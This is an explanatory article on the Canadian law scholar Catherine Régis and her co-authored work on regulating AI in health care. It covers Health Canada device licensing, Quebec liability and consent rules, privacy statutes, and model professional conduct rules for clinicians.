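# Catherine Régis on governing artificial intelligence in health care

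## The 2021 chapter on Canada's divided health law

Catherine Régis is a Canadian law professor who studies how governments, professions and courts should deal with artificial intelligence (AI), especially in health care. She teaches at the Université de Montréal and is an associate member of Mila, a Montreal institute for AI research. According to her profile at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), *Catherine Régis*, she also holds a chair in AI and human rights and co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program at CIFAR. Most of her writing on health AI is co-written. She and the health-law scholar Colleen Flood co-lead Machine MD, a research project on regulating health AI, and have edited a comparative book, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which is in press.

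AI systems are programs that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. In medicine, most use methods that learn from data. Canadian clinicians use them to read scans, spot patients at risk and write up notes. In June 2025, a federally funded program gave 10,000 primary care clinicians licences for AI scribes, which draft clinical reports from conversations with patients, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide by the law firm Gowling WLG. No single Canadian authority is responsible for all these tools. In *AI and Health Law*, Régis and Flood (2021) asked how that division of authority affects good and bad products.

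### Who regulates what

Canada's constitution splits health between the federal and provincial governments. Under the Food and Drugs Act, the federal department Health Canada decides which medical devices companies may sell. The Act rests partly on Parliament's power over criminal law, so breaking its rules is an offence. A first summary conviction over a medical device can bring a fine of up to $250,000, six months in prison, or both. Critics often say that a purely regulatory scheme is not a proper use of the criminal power. Da Silva, Flood and Herder (2022), in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, credit the 2021 chapter with the suggestion that a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on genetic discrimination may support a regime based on criminal law.

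The provinces run and pay for most care, and they write most of the rules on patient safety and health data. They delegate the supervision of doctors, nurses and other professionals to bodies that the professions largely run. Courts decide who compensates an injured patient, under the law of negligence in most of the country and under civil law in Quebec.

Suppose a Montreal hospital buys a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. Health Canada licenses the program for sale. Quebec statutes govern the scans, the physicians' professional order can discipline a doctor who relies on the program carelessly, and a Quebec court decides who pays if it misses a stroke. Each of these four jobs can be done properly without anyone checking whether they work together.

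### How a device gets its licence

Licensing begins with the developer deciding whether its product is a medical device. The legal definition covers articles used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, from bandages to pacemakers, and software alone can qualify. Health Canada's guidance excludes scheduling programs, wellness apps and electronic patient records. It also excludes software that meets all four of these conditions: it does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image or signal; it displays, analyzes or prints medical information; it only supports a professional's decision; and its maker does not intend it to replace clinical judgment. The rules therefore cover a program that analyzes X-rays but may not cover one that suggests treatments from written records.

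The licensing rules also depend on whether a program is sold. Da Silva and colleagues read them to mean that a hospital that builds a program for its own wards needs no licence, as long as it does not sell the program or run a formal clinical trial on it.

A developer whose product counts as a device then chooses its risk class, from I (lowest) to IV. For software, the class depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how directly the output influences care. Health Canada lists software for assessing range of motion in rehabilitation as an example of Class I. A "closed-loop" system, which senses, interprets and treats a condition without human intervention, belongs in Class IV, and in theory its developer cannot avoid that class by promising human oversight. Health Canada can reclassify a device, but Da Silva and colleagues found no public evidence of routine audits of developers'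 choices.

Importers and sellers need an establishment licence for devices of any class. For Classes II to IV, the manufacturer also needs a licence for the device itself and a certificate from an outside auditor that its quality management meets an international standard. All devices must meet basic safety rules, but only applications for Classes III and IV must include positive evidence from studies, and only Class IV seems to require detailed clinical studies. A Class II program can therefore reach hospitals without its maker submitting any study of how well it works.

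After a device is sold, manufacturers and importers must report incidents and summarize safety problems, every two years for Class II devices and every year for Classes III and IV. Hospitals have 30 days to report a device failure that killed or seriously harmed someone, or could do so if it recurred. Individual doctors mostly have no such duty, though they may be the first to notice that a program has started making errors. Since June 2021, Health Canada has been able to order new tests of a device already on the market. It must have reasonable grounds to do so, for instance that the balance of risk and benefit has changed significantly, and must consider less burdensome ways of getting the information. It can also suspend licences and order recalls.

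All of this suits a product that stays the same, but an "adaptive" system keeps learning after approval, so the version in use may differ from the one whose test results Health Canada reviewed. The regulations require software to perform as its manufacturer intended and require a licence amendment for every "significant change". Da Silva and colleagues concluded that these rules made it nearly impossible to license an adaptive device, and Health Canada had not approved one when they wrote.

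Freezing the program doesn't fully solve the problem either. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Health Canada digital health head says AI/ML guidance imminent*, reported a talk by Marc Lamoureux, who manages the department's digital health division. Lamoureux said that models degrade, some faster than others, and warned that "performance today isn't necessarily performance for tomorrow." The regulator therefore has to weigh the risk that an unlocked system can change until it no longer matches the evidence against the risk that a locked one can become outdated while its licence is still valid.

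### The argument of "AI and Health Law"

Régis and Flood start from people's expectation that AI in medicine will track patient data, triage, diagnose, choose treatments and deliver some care, and that it may replace some human caregivers and experts as well as assist them. If even part of this happens, the law's ability to separate useful products from harmful ones will matter a great deal.

Their central premise is that nobody had assessed the ability of Canada's direct regulation, professional self-regulation and civil liability, taken together, to encourage "good" AI and deter "bad" uses of it. They therefore need to show only that no one can say whether the law works, not that it fails.

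They infer from this that a hospital or developer may avoid a promising tool if it is unsure what privacy law requires or who would be liable for an error. They add that several task forces and scholars already want legal reform to deal with algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse results for some groups of patients. They conclude that health care needs clearer regulation and evidence on whether and how current laws should change. They think this will be hard in Canada because patient safety and privacy laws differ across provinces and territories and because the country has long relied on professions to regulate themselves.

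The claim is modest and so hard to refute, but one step is weaker than the rest. The lack of an assessment does not show that the people who must obey the law are uncertain about it. A hospital's lawyer may know the provincial privacy statute well even if no scholar has studied its effect on AI. Régis and Flood say only that uncertainty "may" get in the way. The natural evidence that it does keep tools out of use would be cases of hospitals that shelved a product on legal advice.

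The two authors ask for evidence on reform as well as clarity, which matters because a clear rule can be a bad one. Ottawa could end much of the doubt by exempting all decision-support software from licensing, but patients would be worse off if this let unsafe programs into use.

### Testing the argument on Health Canada

Da Silva, Flood and Herder carried out part of the missing assessment in a 2022 article. Régis was not an author, but Flood was, and the article draws openly on the 2021 chapter, so it extends the chapter's argument more than it independently checks it. It covers only Health Canada's regulation of devices. They describe it as the first detailed account of how Canadian device rules apply to AI in health care, which supports the chapter's premise, at least for devices, that nobody had yet done this work.

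The chapter's findings solidly support the worry about bad products. Developers choose their own risk class. Tools built in-house and many decision-support tools escape review, even though people tend to defer too readily to a machine's advice (automation bias). The safety review did not explicitly cover algorithmic bias, so a program that recognized skin cancer well on white patients and poorly on others might pass. Monitoring after sale was limited, and the public record of enforcement was even more limited. A 2021 search found 4,443 device inspections since 2011, but the published results on compliance and enforcement did not account for all of them.

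The article offers less support for the other worry, that legal uncertainty keeps good products out. Its best example of a blocked technology is the adaptive system, but a fairly clear rule kept it out. This is a reason to change the law, but it differs from the one Régis and Flood put first.

In 2019 Parliament amended the Food and Drugs Act to let the minister of health create a tailored route to market for unusual products, and Health Canada proposed using it first for adaptive devices. Da Silva and colleagues saw an opportunity in this, but they feared that a regulator anxious not to hold back Canadian industry would accept promises of monitoring after sale instead of requiring testing beforehand. They were also uneasy that a 2019 Health Canada paper had mentioned a "concierge service". They proposed that adaptive systems be proven in clinical trials before sale, with randomized trials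 as the default until better standards exist. Because trials are expensive and might keep a small company from ever reaching the market, they argued that the federal government should help pay for them.

Da Silva and colleagues wanted Health Canada to treat bias as a safety problem. They had a precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration, which began asking drug makers in 1956 for evidence that their products worked, reasoning that no drug is risk-free and so its safety depends on its usefulness. Congress gave the agency explicit power to demand such evidence only in 1962. But Da Silva and colleagues did not support a ban on systems trained on unrepresentative data. Most developers rely on large shared databases, many of them American and some with no data on children, and a ban could deny these systems to the patients it was meant to protect. They preferred that developers explain the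 gaps in their data, that labels carry warnings where needed, and that the federal government fund better datasets.

Their case for including privacy in the safety review is weaker because, as they admitted, it might test the limits of federal jurisdiction. The rules on sharing health information are mainly provincial. The split in authority that Régis and Flood described in 2021 therefore limits how far reform of any one layer can go.

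### Whether general laws are enough

A sceptic could reply that Canada already has the law it needs. Doctors adopted X-rays, lasers and electronic records without a statute for each. Negligence law asks what a reasonable practitioner would have done, and judges can apply that standard to a doctor who used an AI system. Human rights tribunals hear complaints of discrimination, and privacy commissioners deal with misused data. The provinces have also been adding rules. According to Chambers, Quebec's statutes require notice of automated decisions and give people a right to human review, and a 2024 Ontario law allows regulations that would make hospitals disclose their use of AI. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence in Canadian healthcare* describes health organizations relying on privacy statutes, professional standards and voluntary codes in place of a general AI law.

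The objection doesn't refute Régis and Flood, who argued that the existing layers of law leave people unsure, not that health AI operates in a legal vacuum. On liability, later evidence supports them. Even a sound general standard can give a hospital little guidance until a judge has applied it, and Chambers reported in 2025 that no Canadian court had yet apportioned responsibility for harm in care influenced by AI. It also reported that the best ways to reduce liability risk remained unclear.

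Some of the trouble also comes from a lack of rules. In 2022 most provincial health privacy laws still exempted data stripped of identifying details, although powerful AI tools make it easier to work out whose data it was. Quebec had begun to regulate such data the year before. And a tribunal hears a discrimination complaint only after the patient has had worse care. Still, the sceptic has a fair point that anyone who wants a new statute should be able to name a case the existing ones would get wrong. That is much easier for in-house hospital tools than for negligence.

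### Federal law since the chapter

Ottawa tried to pass a general statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required risk assessments, measures against bias and public reporting for "high-impact" systems. Scassa, in *Regulating AI in Canada*, observed that the bill left much of its content to later regulations, including the definition of high impact. A hospital could not have been sure whether its triage software counted. AIDA as drafted might have worsened the kind of uncertainty that Régis and Flood had in mind for some years.

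The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) lapsed in January 2025. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) attribute this to delays that resulted from missed opportunities in developing the bill, and note how closely its sponsors tied it to economic development. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, an article in the medical journal *NEJM AI* criticized AIDA as too broad and lacking specific provisions on safety, bias, transparency and patient privacy, and called for sector-specific rules. The government has since confirmed that it will not revive the bill.

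The more useful change came from the device regulator, Health Canada, which published guidance on February 5, 2025 for manufacturers seeking licences for machine-learning devices in Classes II, III and IV (Smart & Biggar, *Medical devices updates*). Its main tool for systems that change is the predetermined change control plan, which Health Canada (2023) had introduced in a draft as a way to authorize planned changes in advance. According to Chen's (2026) guide for manufacturers, *Health Canada Machine Learning Medical Device (MLMD) Guidance 2026*, the maker sets out which changes it expects to make, what data it will retrain the model on, how it will test each new version and how it will return to the old one if performance drops. Changes within the authorized plan need no licence amendment. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules on significant changes, and altering the plan itself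 requires an amendment.

This eases the problem that Da Silva and colleagues described, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. A company that retrains its model every few months on new scans can write such a plan, but the approach is poorly suited to a system that changes continuously in ways nobody can specify beforehand.

Health Canada has also acted on bias and monitoring. Lamoureux said that the guidance would cover bias and how well training data represent the Canadian population, and that the department had begun to make monitoring after sale a licence condition for some higher-risk devices. Mondaq's *Pre-market considerations for machine learning-enabled medical devices* adds that applicants should now describe how they followed good machine learning practice, a set of principles that Canadian, American and British regulators agreed in 2021. Chen reports that since January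 2026 the minister has also been able to impose or change licence conditions at any point in a device's life. But guidance on licence applications does nothing about tools that don't need one, so a hospital that builds its own program is in the same position as in 2022.

Parliament, meanwhile, has returned to privacy law with Bill C-36, which the government introduced on June 15, 2026, at the end of a sitting. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, reported that the government also issued a new AI strategy during that sitting. The bill would replace the federal privacy law for the private sector and create a new regulator. Gowling WLG puts the penalties at up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for certain offences. WeirFoulds, in *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law*, finds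 nothing in the bill equivalent to AIDA, but the bill would require organizations to explain some automated predictions, recommendations and decisions to the people concerned. In mid-September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, still described its fate as a matter for the fall session.

Even if Bill C-36 passes, it may change little in much of health care. MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* advises organizations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activities. That includes a company selling a symptom-checking app, but provincial law governs most of what happens in a public hospital. A patient's right to an explanation, or to human review of the software's decision, would therefore still depend on the province.

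## The 2022 brief on consent and liability

In March 2022, Régis and nine co-authors gave Quebec's health ministry a legal brief surveying the province's law, prepared through OBVIA, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI. *Aspects juridiques de l'IA en santé* ("Legal aspects of AI in health") (Régis, Beetz and colleagues, 2022) concentrated on systems that learn from data, because people often can't explain their results and biased data can distort them.

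They read the Quebec and federal statutes that might apply, the scholarly literature, and guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization. On February 3, 2022, they also searched three legal databases for rulings that mentioned AI, machine learning or decision-making together with health. They found no Quebec or Canadian ruling on AI in health care. Their discussion of liability is therefore a forecast of how judges might apply general rules.

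The courts have added little since 2022. In a master's thesis, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Healthcare*, Thiyagaratnam (2025) reported very few Canadian cases that deal directly with AI in clinical settings and instead studied three disputes on related matters, including one about an app company's handling of its users' data.

On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in a dispute between an association of residential-care operators and Santé Québec, the agency that runs the public health network. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that the award relied on nonexistent precedents, probably invented by an AI system, and that the judge held that an arbitrator could not delegate the power to decide. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the court left room for minor or secondary uses of AI. The case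 did not involve patient care, and it is a poor guide to malpractice because parties choose an arbitrator to decide in person, whereas doctors properly rely on laboratories, colleagues and machines every day.

### When a patient must be told

Article 10 of Quebec's Civil Code requires a patient's free and informed consent to care, and professionals must explain the risks and benefits of what they propose. Régis and colleagues say patients should be told about significant risks that could come from using an AI system or from not using it, but they do not conclude that a doctor must mention every program involved.

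The purpose of consent is to let patients choose what best fits their needs and priorities. A program that books appointments gives a patient nothing medical to decide, but one whose output determines whether she has a biopsy might, especially if it works less well on people like her. If a hospital owns a tool that catches tumours radiologists tend to miss, a patient may also want to know that her doctor did not use it.

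Régis and colleagues treat digital literacy among professionals and managers, along with enough transparency about the system, as the counterpart of patient consent, because doctors can't explain what they don't understand. Transparency here means knowing which variables the system considers, what types of data it uses and where its blind spots are. Much of this is possible even when nobody can follow the system's calculations. For example, a doctor can learn that a program's training data included few patients under 40 without knowing why it flagged a particular scan.

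A risk-based duty depends on the doctor recognizing the risk, which is hardest with a badly documented tool. French law has a simpler rule. According to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, a professional who decides to use a medical device with AI must inform the patient, though the article of law that creates this duty contains no penalty of its own. Compliance with such a rule is easier to check, but once most scans pass through software, patients may learn very little from a routine notice. A lawyer interviewed in Canadian Lawyer's *As AI expands in health care, regulation and the law* expects that Canadian patients will probably be entitled to know how far their doctor relies on AI.

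A patient who was not told can win compensation only if she also shows that the information would have changed her decision and that a different decision would have prevented her injury.

### Proving discrimination

Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination on grounds such as colour, sex, language and social condition, whether or not anyone intended it. Régis and colleagues take a three-part test from the province's human rights commission. An AI system discriminates if it creates (1) a distinction, exclusion or preference, (2) based on a prohibited ground, (3) that destroys or compromises the exercise of a right the Charter protects.

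For example, a skin-cancer program might miss more melanomas on dark skin because its developers trained it mostly on images of white patients. The gap in error rates is the distinction, colour is the ground, and the patient's right to personal security is at stake; it doesn't matter that the developers meant no harm.

All this would be hard for the patient to prove. She knows only her own result, and one missed melanoma does not show a pattern. She needs error rates by skin colour, which the company or hospital may hold or may never have calculated. The commission pointed to two obstacles. Health care mixes public and private bodies with different rules on access to data, and the technology is complex and opaque. Régis and colleagues add that the more a system learns by itself and changes over time, the harder its results are to explain. Because of such changes, the version that misread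 her mole may no longer exist when the case is heard.

The 2022 brief recommends that the ministry and hospitals demand guarantees about bias before they bring a system into the network, and that the ministry check its own data for harmful bias before giving developers access. Unlike an individual patient, a large buyer has the leverage to insist on test results for each group of patients.

### A wrong reading of a scan

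In the brief's fictional case, a company sells an AI system to a hospital, where a doctor uses it to decide whether a lesion on a scan is cancerous. The system is wrong, the doctor relies on it, and the patient is misdiagnosed. Régis and colleagues list questions to ask about the doctor, the hospital and the company, but do not answer them.

The Civil Code gives some of the answers. Under article 1457, people who fail to act as a reasonable person would in the circumstances must compensate those they injure as a result. The patient must prove fault, injury and causation on the balance of probabilities. Suppose the program labels a cancerous lung nodule benign, the doctor sends the patient home, and another doctor finds the cancer eight months later.

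Doctors owe their patients reasonable care, not a correct diagnosis, so missing the nodule does not by itself prove fault. Fault depends on what a competent colleague would have done with the same scan and program. If the nodule was plain to see, accepting the program's answer without checking the scan was probably a fault. If most specialists would have missed it too, relying on a well-tested program may have been reasonable. It also matters whether the doctor understood the program well enough to know when to doubt it.

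The injury is the harm the delay caused the patient, such as harsher treatment or a shorter life. Causation may be the hardest part, for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Laferrière v. Lawson* (1991), a Quebec case about a doctor who did not tell a patient she had breast cancer, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to compensate the loss of a chance of recovery as such. If the patient's chance of a cure was 40% at the first scan and 20% eight months later, treatment would probably have failed either way. She could still claim for extra suffering the delay caused, but not for the reduced chance of a cure.

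Régis and colleagues ask whether the hospital maintained the equipment properly and whether an employee, such as a nurse or a medical resident, made a mistake in using the system. Under article 1463, employers are liable for faults that their employees commit at work. Most Quebec doctors are not hospital employees, so the hospital is not automatically liable for the doctor's fault. The patient could argue that the hospital should have tested the program on its own scanners or trained its staff. She would then have to connect that failure to her scan, for example by showing that the hospital had not installed an update that fixed this error.

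For the company, the brief's questions are whether the algorithm was badly built, whether the company disclosed the risks and whether it was negligent. The patient may not need to prove negligence, because Articles 1468 and 1469 make manufacturers, distributors and suppliers liable to third parties for safety defects. A product has a safety defect when it lacks the safety that people are normally entitled to expect, for example because of poor design or inadequate warnings.

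But a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. Every diagnostic test misses some cases, and if the company accurately stated that its program misses 5% of cancers, this patient may be among the 5%. Her case is stronger if the program fails far more often on images from the hospital's brand of scanner and the company gave no warning. Under article 1473, the company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have known of the defect, given the state of knowledge when it supplied the product, and that it did not neglect its duty to inform once it knew. It might also argue that software alone is not a "movable thing", the kind of product these articles cover.

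Régis and colleagues worry that a "black box", a system too complex for people to follow, will make causation harder to prove, because nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the system or with the doctor. The difficulty is real, but the patient doesn't always need to show how the system works. An expert can say whether a competent doctor would have seen the nodule, and can run the program on similar scans to see how often it fails. Article 1480 also helps when several people commit faults that could each have caused the injury and it is impossible to know which one did. It makes each person liable for the whole amount, but the patient must still prove that each was at fault.

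### Two variations on the case

Suppose the program correctly flags the nodule and the doctor dismisses the warning. Disagreeing with the program is not a fault in itself, and a doctor who noted that the shadow was an old scar, visible on earlier scans, would have a good defence. The defence is weaker if the doctor recorded no reason. The lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer thinks that a doctor who departs from a reputable tool's diagnosis will probably have to justify the decision and let the patient decide whether to accept the explanation. Hendry (2025), in *Part 1: AI in clinical decision-making*, an article produced with a law firm that represents injured patients, writes that courts might fault doctors for not using a tool that has become standard practice. The brief had already listed this as a possible source of liability.

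The company did nothing wrong in this version, unless the program raised so many false alarms that doctors had learned to ignore it. In that case the patient would also ask what the hospital knew about the false alarms.

Now suppose the program read such nodules well when Health Canada licensed it, but a later update made it worse at spotting small ones. If nobody told the doctor, the doctor's reliance on the program looks reasonable. The hospital's liability depends on whether it knew about the update and checked the results. The company is the most exposed to liability because it could have tested the new version before releasing it.

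The case is harder if the program changed by learning from the hospital's own scans. The company can argue the defect arose after it supplied the product, and the hospital can argue it could not control the learning. The patient may be unable to show which is right unless someone kept a copy of the version that read her scan.

### One enterprise in place of three defendants

Working out which of three defendants is at fault takes time and expert witnesses, and a patient may lose against all of them. In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), Benny Chan proposed treating doctors, manufacturers and hospitals as a single enterprise under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The patient in the scan case would not have to prove who was at fault. Chan argued that AI systems are too complex, opaque and unpredictable for traditional rules,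 and that patients may go uncompensated without a principled way to divide responsibility. Chan also expected the arrangement to give all three strong incentives to take care.

Régis and colleagues instead look at which existing rules fit the facts, such as the hospital's contract with the company or the doctor's duties to the patient. This is slower, but it keeps a careful doctor from being held liable for a company's mistake. Quebec law already provides part of what Chan wants, through liability for safety defects and article 1480.

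If strict liability makes the enterprise pay for every cancer the program misses, a patient whose scan went through the program gets compensation, while a patient whose radiologist reasonably missed the same nodule gets nothing. A hospital could then save money by refusing a program that would find more cancers. Limiting liability to defective systems would avoid this, but would bring back the argument over what counts as a defect.

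Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, suggested a narrower form of enterprise liability. Hospitals would answer broadly for negligent injuries within their systems, but liability would shift to a developer that withheld information hospitals needed to adapt and monitor its product. This proposal fits the concerns of Régis and colleagues better because it rewards companies for transparency. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch the principles of tort law too far. The idea is still under discussion, however, and Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of MedTech*, considers common enterprise liability for adaptive and opaque systems.

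### When liability favours the machine

Liability rules also influence how doctors work before anyone is hurt. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, warned that American malpractice law could push doctors to rely on AI too much. They argued that once a system is demonstrably better at a kind of diagnosis, courts will treat using it as part of the standard of care. A doctor who overrides it, even for good reasons, then takes "a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals will need and train fewer specialists, and eventually machines will produce most of the diagnoses in medical databases. If the system keeps making the same mistake and doctors keep acting on it, there will be no data from which to learn a better answer.

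Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies, including a rule that a doctor who overrules the system is liable only for gross negligence. They feared that doctors would then overrule it too often, harming patients whom the system had diagnosed correctly. They preferred to define the standard of care as the system plus meaningful review by a doctor. They admitted that this would be expensive, that courts would have to work out what "meaningful" requires, and that it might still not produce enough human diagnoses to train future systems.

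Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disputes the first step, arguing that doctors have a duty to use or rely on AI only where their institution has endorsed the system and it is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgement about the individual patient. Better average results alone would not create that duty. This seems right, since a program can beat doctors overall and still do badly on children or on one type of scanner.

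The warning applies less directly to Quebec than to the United States. Froomkin and colleagues thought that countries with centralized public health systems might find an administrative solution. Quebec's ministry could, for example, pay radiologists to read a sample of scans without the program's help. But a Quebec doctor who had to justify every disagreement with the program, and never an agreement, would learn to defer to it just as an American doctor would. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the doctor had used reasonable judgement, both when the doctor followed the program and when the doctor overrode it.

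### Reporting problems and buying systems

Régis and colleagues want people in the health system to have a way to report harmful effects of AI to developers, hospitals or others. They suggest a register of adverse effects or, as an option to study, the forms that Quebec institutions already use for incidents and accidents in care. Either would help people detect errors that look like bad luck in isolation. A radiologist who sees one strange result may blame the image, while someone reading 30 reports from different hospitals could spot a faulty software update. Either would also partly fill a gap in the federal rules, which mostly do not require individual doctors to report device failures.

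Régis and colleagues urge the public sector to build enough expertise to negotiate contracts with companies. If the ministry and hospitals don't understand the technology, companies may persuade them to accept too much of the risk. Companies may also take too much of the benefit, although the systems depend on patient data, which Régis and colleagues regard as ultimately a common good.

In the American case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the licence for heart-disease prevention software left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those issues.

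A Quebec company could not use a contract in quite this way, because article 1474 of the Civil Code forbids people to exclude or limit their liability for bodily injury to others. But the contract could require the hospital to reimburse the company for any damages it pays, so public money would ultimately compensate the patient for the company's defect. A hospital that followed the brief's advice would look for such clauses. It could also ask for notice of every update, results for different groups of patients, and records of which version analyzed each scan.

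### Privacy and health information

The brief appeared while Quebec was reforming its privacy laws. A 2021 statute, often called Law 25, was to take effect in stages. It generally limits organizations to using personal information for the purpose for which they collected it, unless the person consents or the law allows otherwise. It also requires express consent for sensitive information, such as some health data.

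Régis and colleagues did not want privacy rules so heavy that they blocked useful research, and cited the argument that shared data could let more groups improve and check algorithms. But they warned that anonymizing data does not remove all risk of identification. Since 2024, a Quebec regulation has required organizations to assess that risk.

The brief also discussed Bill 19, a proposed law on health information. The bill lapsed before the 2022 election, but the legislature passed a successor in 2023, the Act respecting health and social services information, which took effect on July 1, 2024. The Act covers health information held by public institutions and many private providers, and governs access by patients, professionals and researchers. Like Bill 19, it requires a privacy assessment for new technology projects and a register of confidentiality incidents.

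Since September 2023, Law 25 has required organizations to give notice when they use personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. On request, they must also explain the main factors behind the decision. For human review, the person can present observations to an employee who can reconsider the decision. The 2024 Act includes a similar notice requirement for health information.

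In 2022 Régis and colleagues were unsure what this duty would cover, because the statute did not define "automated processing". They thought the term might include a doctor's decision based on an AI system's output, but might exclude decisions with significant human involvement. The word "exclusively" supports the narrower reading. Patients would have to be notified if a program ranked them on a waiting list with no human involvement. In the scan case a doctor made the diagnosis, so the patient would probably have to rely on the law of consent to learn that a program had analysed her scan.

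## The 2023 draft code of conduct for health professionals

Quebec's professional orders can tell doctors how they should use an AI system before a patient comes to harm, while a court rules on a doctor's conduct only afterward. Corbett and Tchatchouang Wanko (2022), in *Les enjeux transversaux au déploiement et à l'utilisation de l'IA*, count 46 of these orders, which regulate 55 professions and more than 410,000 people.

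In January 2023, Régis and the lawyer Marco Laverdière published ten model rules on AI for the professional orders in health care and human relations, a sector that includes doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The French text is *Soutenir l’encadrement des pratiques professionnelles en matière d’intelligence artificielle*, and they announced an English version in *Health Professionals and AI* (2023). They call the rules a "prototype", a first model to try out. Laverdière was also secretary and director general of the optometrists' order, so he had first-hand knowledge of the system and some stake in it.

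### Why the orders

Most of the people who run each order are members of the profession, usually elected by their colleagues. An order's code of conduct is a binding regulation. The order can inspect members' work, investigate them, require them to take courses and start disciplinary proceedings against them. The provincial government supervises the orders and has powers over the regulations they adopt.

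Laverdière and Régis think these powers could help fill a gap, since Health Canada mainly reviews products before sale, whereas an order supervises the people who use them afterwards. An order's rules bind clinicians in both public hospitals and private clinics, whoever pays for the care. Orders also meet their members at courses and congresses, so they may hear early about problems with a tool. Laverdière and Régis want orders to act as "integrators" that turn other bodies' rules on devices, privacy and consent into duties that a physiotherapist, for example, can apply when treating a patient.

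This seems a sensible division of labour, but an order has authority only over its own members. It can discipline a nurse for using a bad program, but usually not the company that sold it or the manager who bought it.

### What the orders told the researchers

The project began in 2019 with a working group of university researchers and delegates from the orders. The group drew up a grid of the ways AI might affect each of the orders' responsibilities. In spring 2021 it used the grid for a survey, which 25 people from orders and partner organizations answered.

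Laverdière and Régis report that, according to a large majority of respondents, professionals were already using AI systems. The raw counts in their notes don't show this, because the question was whether an order's members used such systems now or might plausibly do so in future. Twenty-one people answered yes, one no and one "I don't know", and two marked the question as not applicable. A respondent could correctly have answered yes even if no member of the order had ever used an AI system. Laverdière and Régis also cite a 2020–21 CIRANO study, *Les pratiques numériques des professionnels au Québec*, in which a third of professionals did not know whether their organization used AI tools.

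Asked about their orders' plans, 14 of the 25 respondents said no measures were planned for the time being. Ten chose training, nine chose guides or guidelines, and six chose regulation; respondents could choose more than one answer. Ontario's regulators don't seem to have been much quicker. In *Regulating professional ethics in a context of technological change* (2024), Adams, Leslie and colleagues examined 63 codes and guidance documents from 26 health regulators there and described regulation of clinical AI as slow to develop.

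From the survey, Laverdière and Régis drew four priorities, in this order:

1. training professionals
2. protecting personal information
3. the quality and safety of practice
4. the orders' own power to intervene when a system is hard to explain, protected by intellectual property or used across borders

In the raw results, the corresponding headings received 15, 14, 11 and 13 votes, so ranking them by votes alone would swap the last two. Laverdière and Régis grouped related headings, which may explain the different order.

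Consent and the quality of the professional relationship got only six votes each, and liability insurance, advertising and fees got none. The statements that would matter most to patients therefore draw less on the orders' stated priorities than on other sources, such as the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI from the Université de Montréal. Laverdière and Régis refer to the declaration after each of the ten statements.

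### Training, data and money

Statement 1 requires professionals to get adequate training in the AI systems available in their field, and especially to know what those they use can and cannot do. Doctors already have to keep their knowledge up to date. The statement adds a rough measure of how much they need to understand: enough to inform the patient and judge the result, but not everything the system does. Laverdière and Régis also worry about "atrophy of judgement", in which professionals come to trust a program blindly out of routine. In their grid, they warn against confining the subject to something like a single three-hour course.

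Two statements protect patients' data. Statement 2 requires professionals who collect personal information that may end up in an AI system to give patients what they need to exercise their rights, and to respect their choices. Privacy statutes already required much of this, but codes of conduct dealt mainly with patients' access to their files and the correction of errors. Under the new rule, a professional who did not disclose a planned AI use could face discipline. Statement 3 requires professionals to keep the data confidential and, when the time comes, to destroy or anonymize it. The orders' rules had set a minimum time for keeping records, since another clinician might need them, whereas privacy law sets a maximum.

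Under Statement 10, professionals must, within their means and subject to patients' rights, contribute to AI that is safe, effective, sustainable and respectful of human diversity. They are to do this by making the information they collect more accessible and by taking part in research. Some codes already required professionals to advance knowledge in their discipline, but a duty to help supply AI systems with data goes well beyond that. It is hard to imagine a disciplinary case about this duty. A family doctor whose records system can't exchange data with others may have had no say in choosing it, and Laverdière and Régis admit that professionals don't always control their technology.

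Statement 6 puts the patient's interest ahead of the professional's, or anyone else's, in the decision to use AI. Professionals must also tell the patient about any financial or other interest they have in the system. Doctors have long had similar rules about drug companies. Half of professionals already feared for their independence from technology companies, according to *Un professionnel sur deux a des craintes concernant son indépendance professionnelle* (2021), a release from the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec, which represents all the orders. In their commentary, Laverdière and Régis add that if a program speeds up a task such as reading X-rays, the fee should reflect the time saved.

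### A patient who says no

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in Quebec City has been forgetting names, and a memory clinic wants to assess her for dementia. The neuropsychologist there normally starts with a program that records patients talking and scores their speech for early signs of disease. The recordings go to the software company's servers. The woman doesn't want that and would rather talk to a person.

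Under Statement 4, a professional must avoid using AI at the expense of mutual trust with the patient. The professional must also respect the patient's choice about its use in her care and, if she refuses, offer a valid alternative within the resources available. The doctors' code already required them to seek a relationship of mutual trust and not to practise impersonally. Statement 4 adds the patient's right to refuse AI and the professional's duty to offer an alternative.

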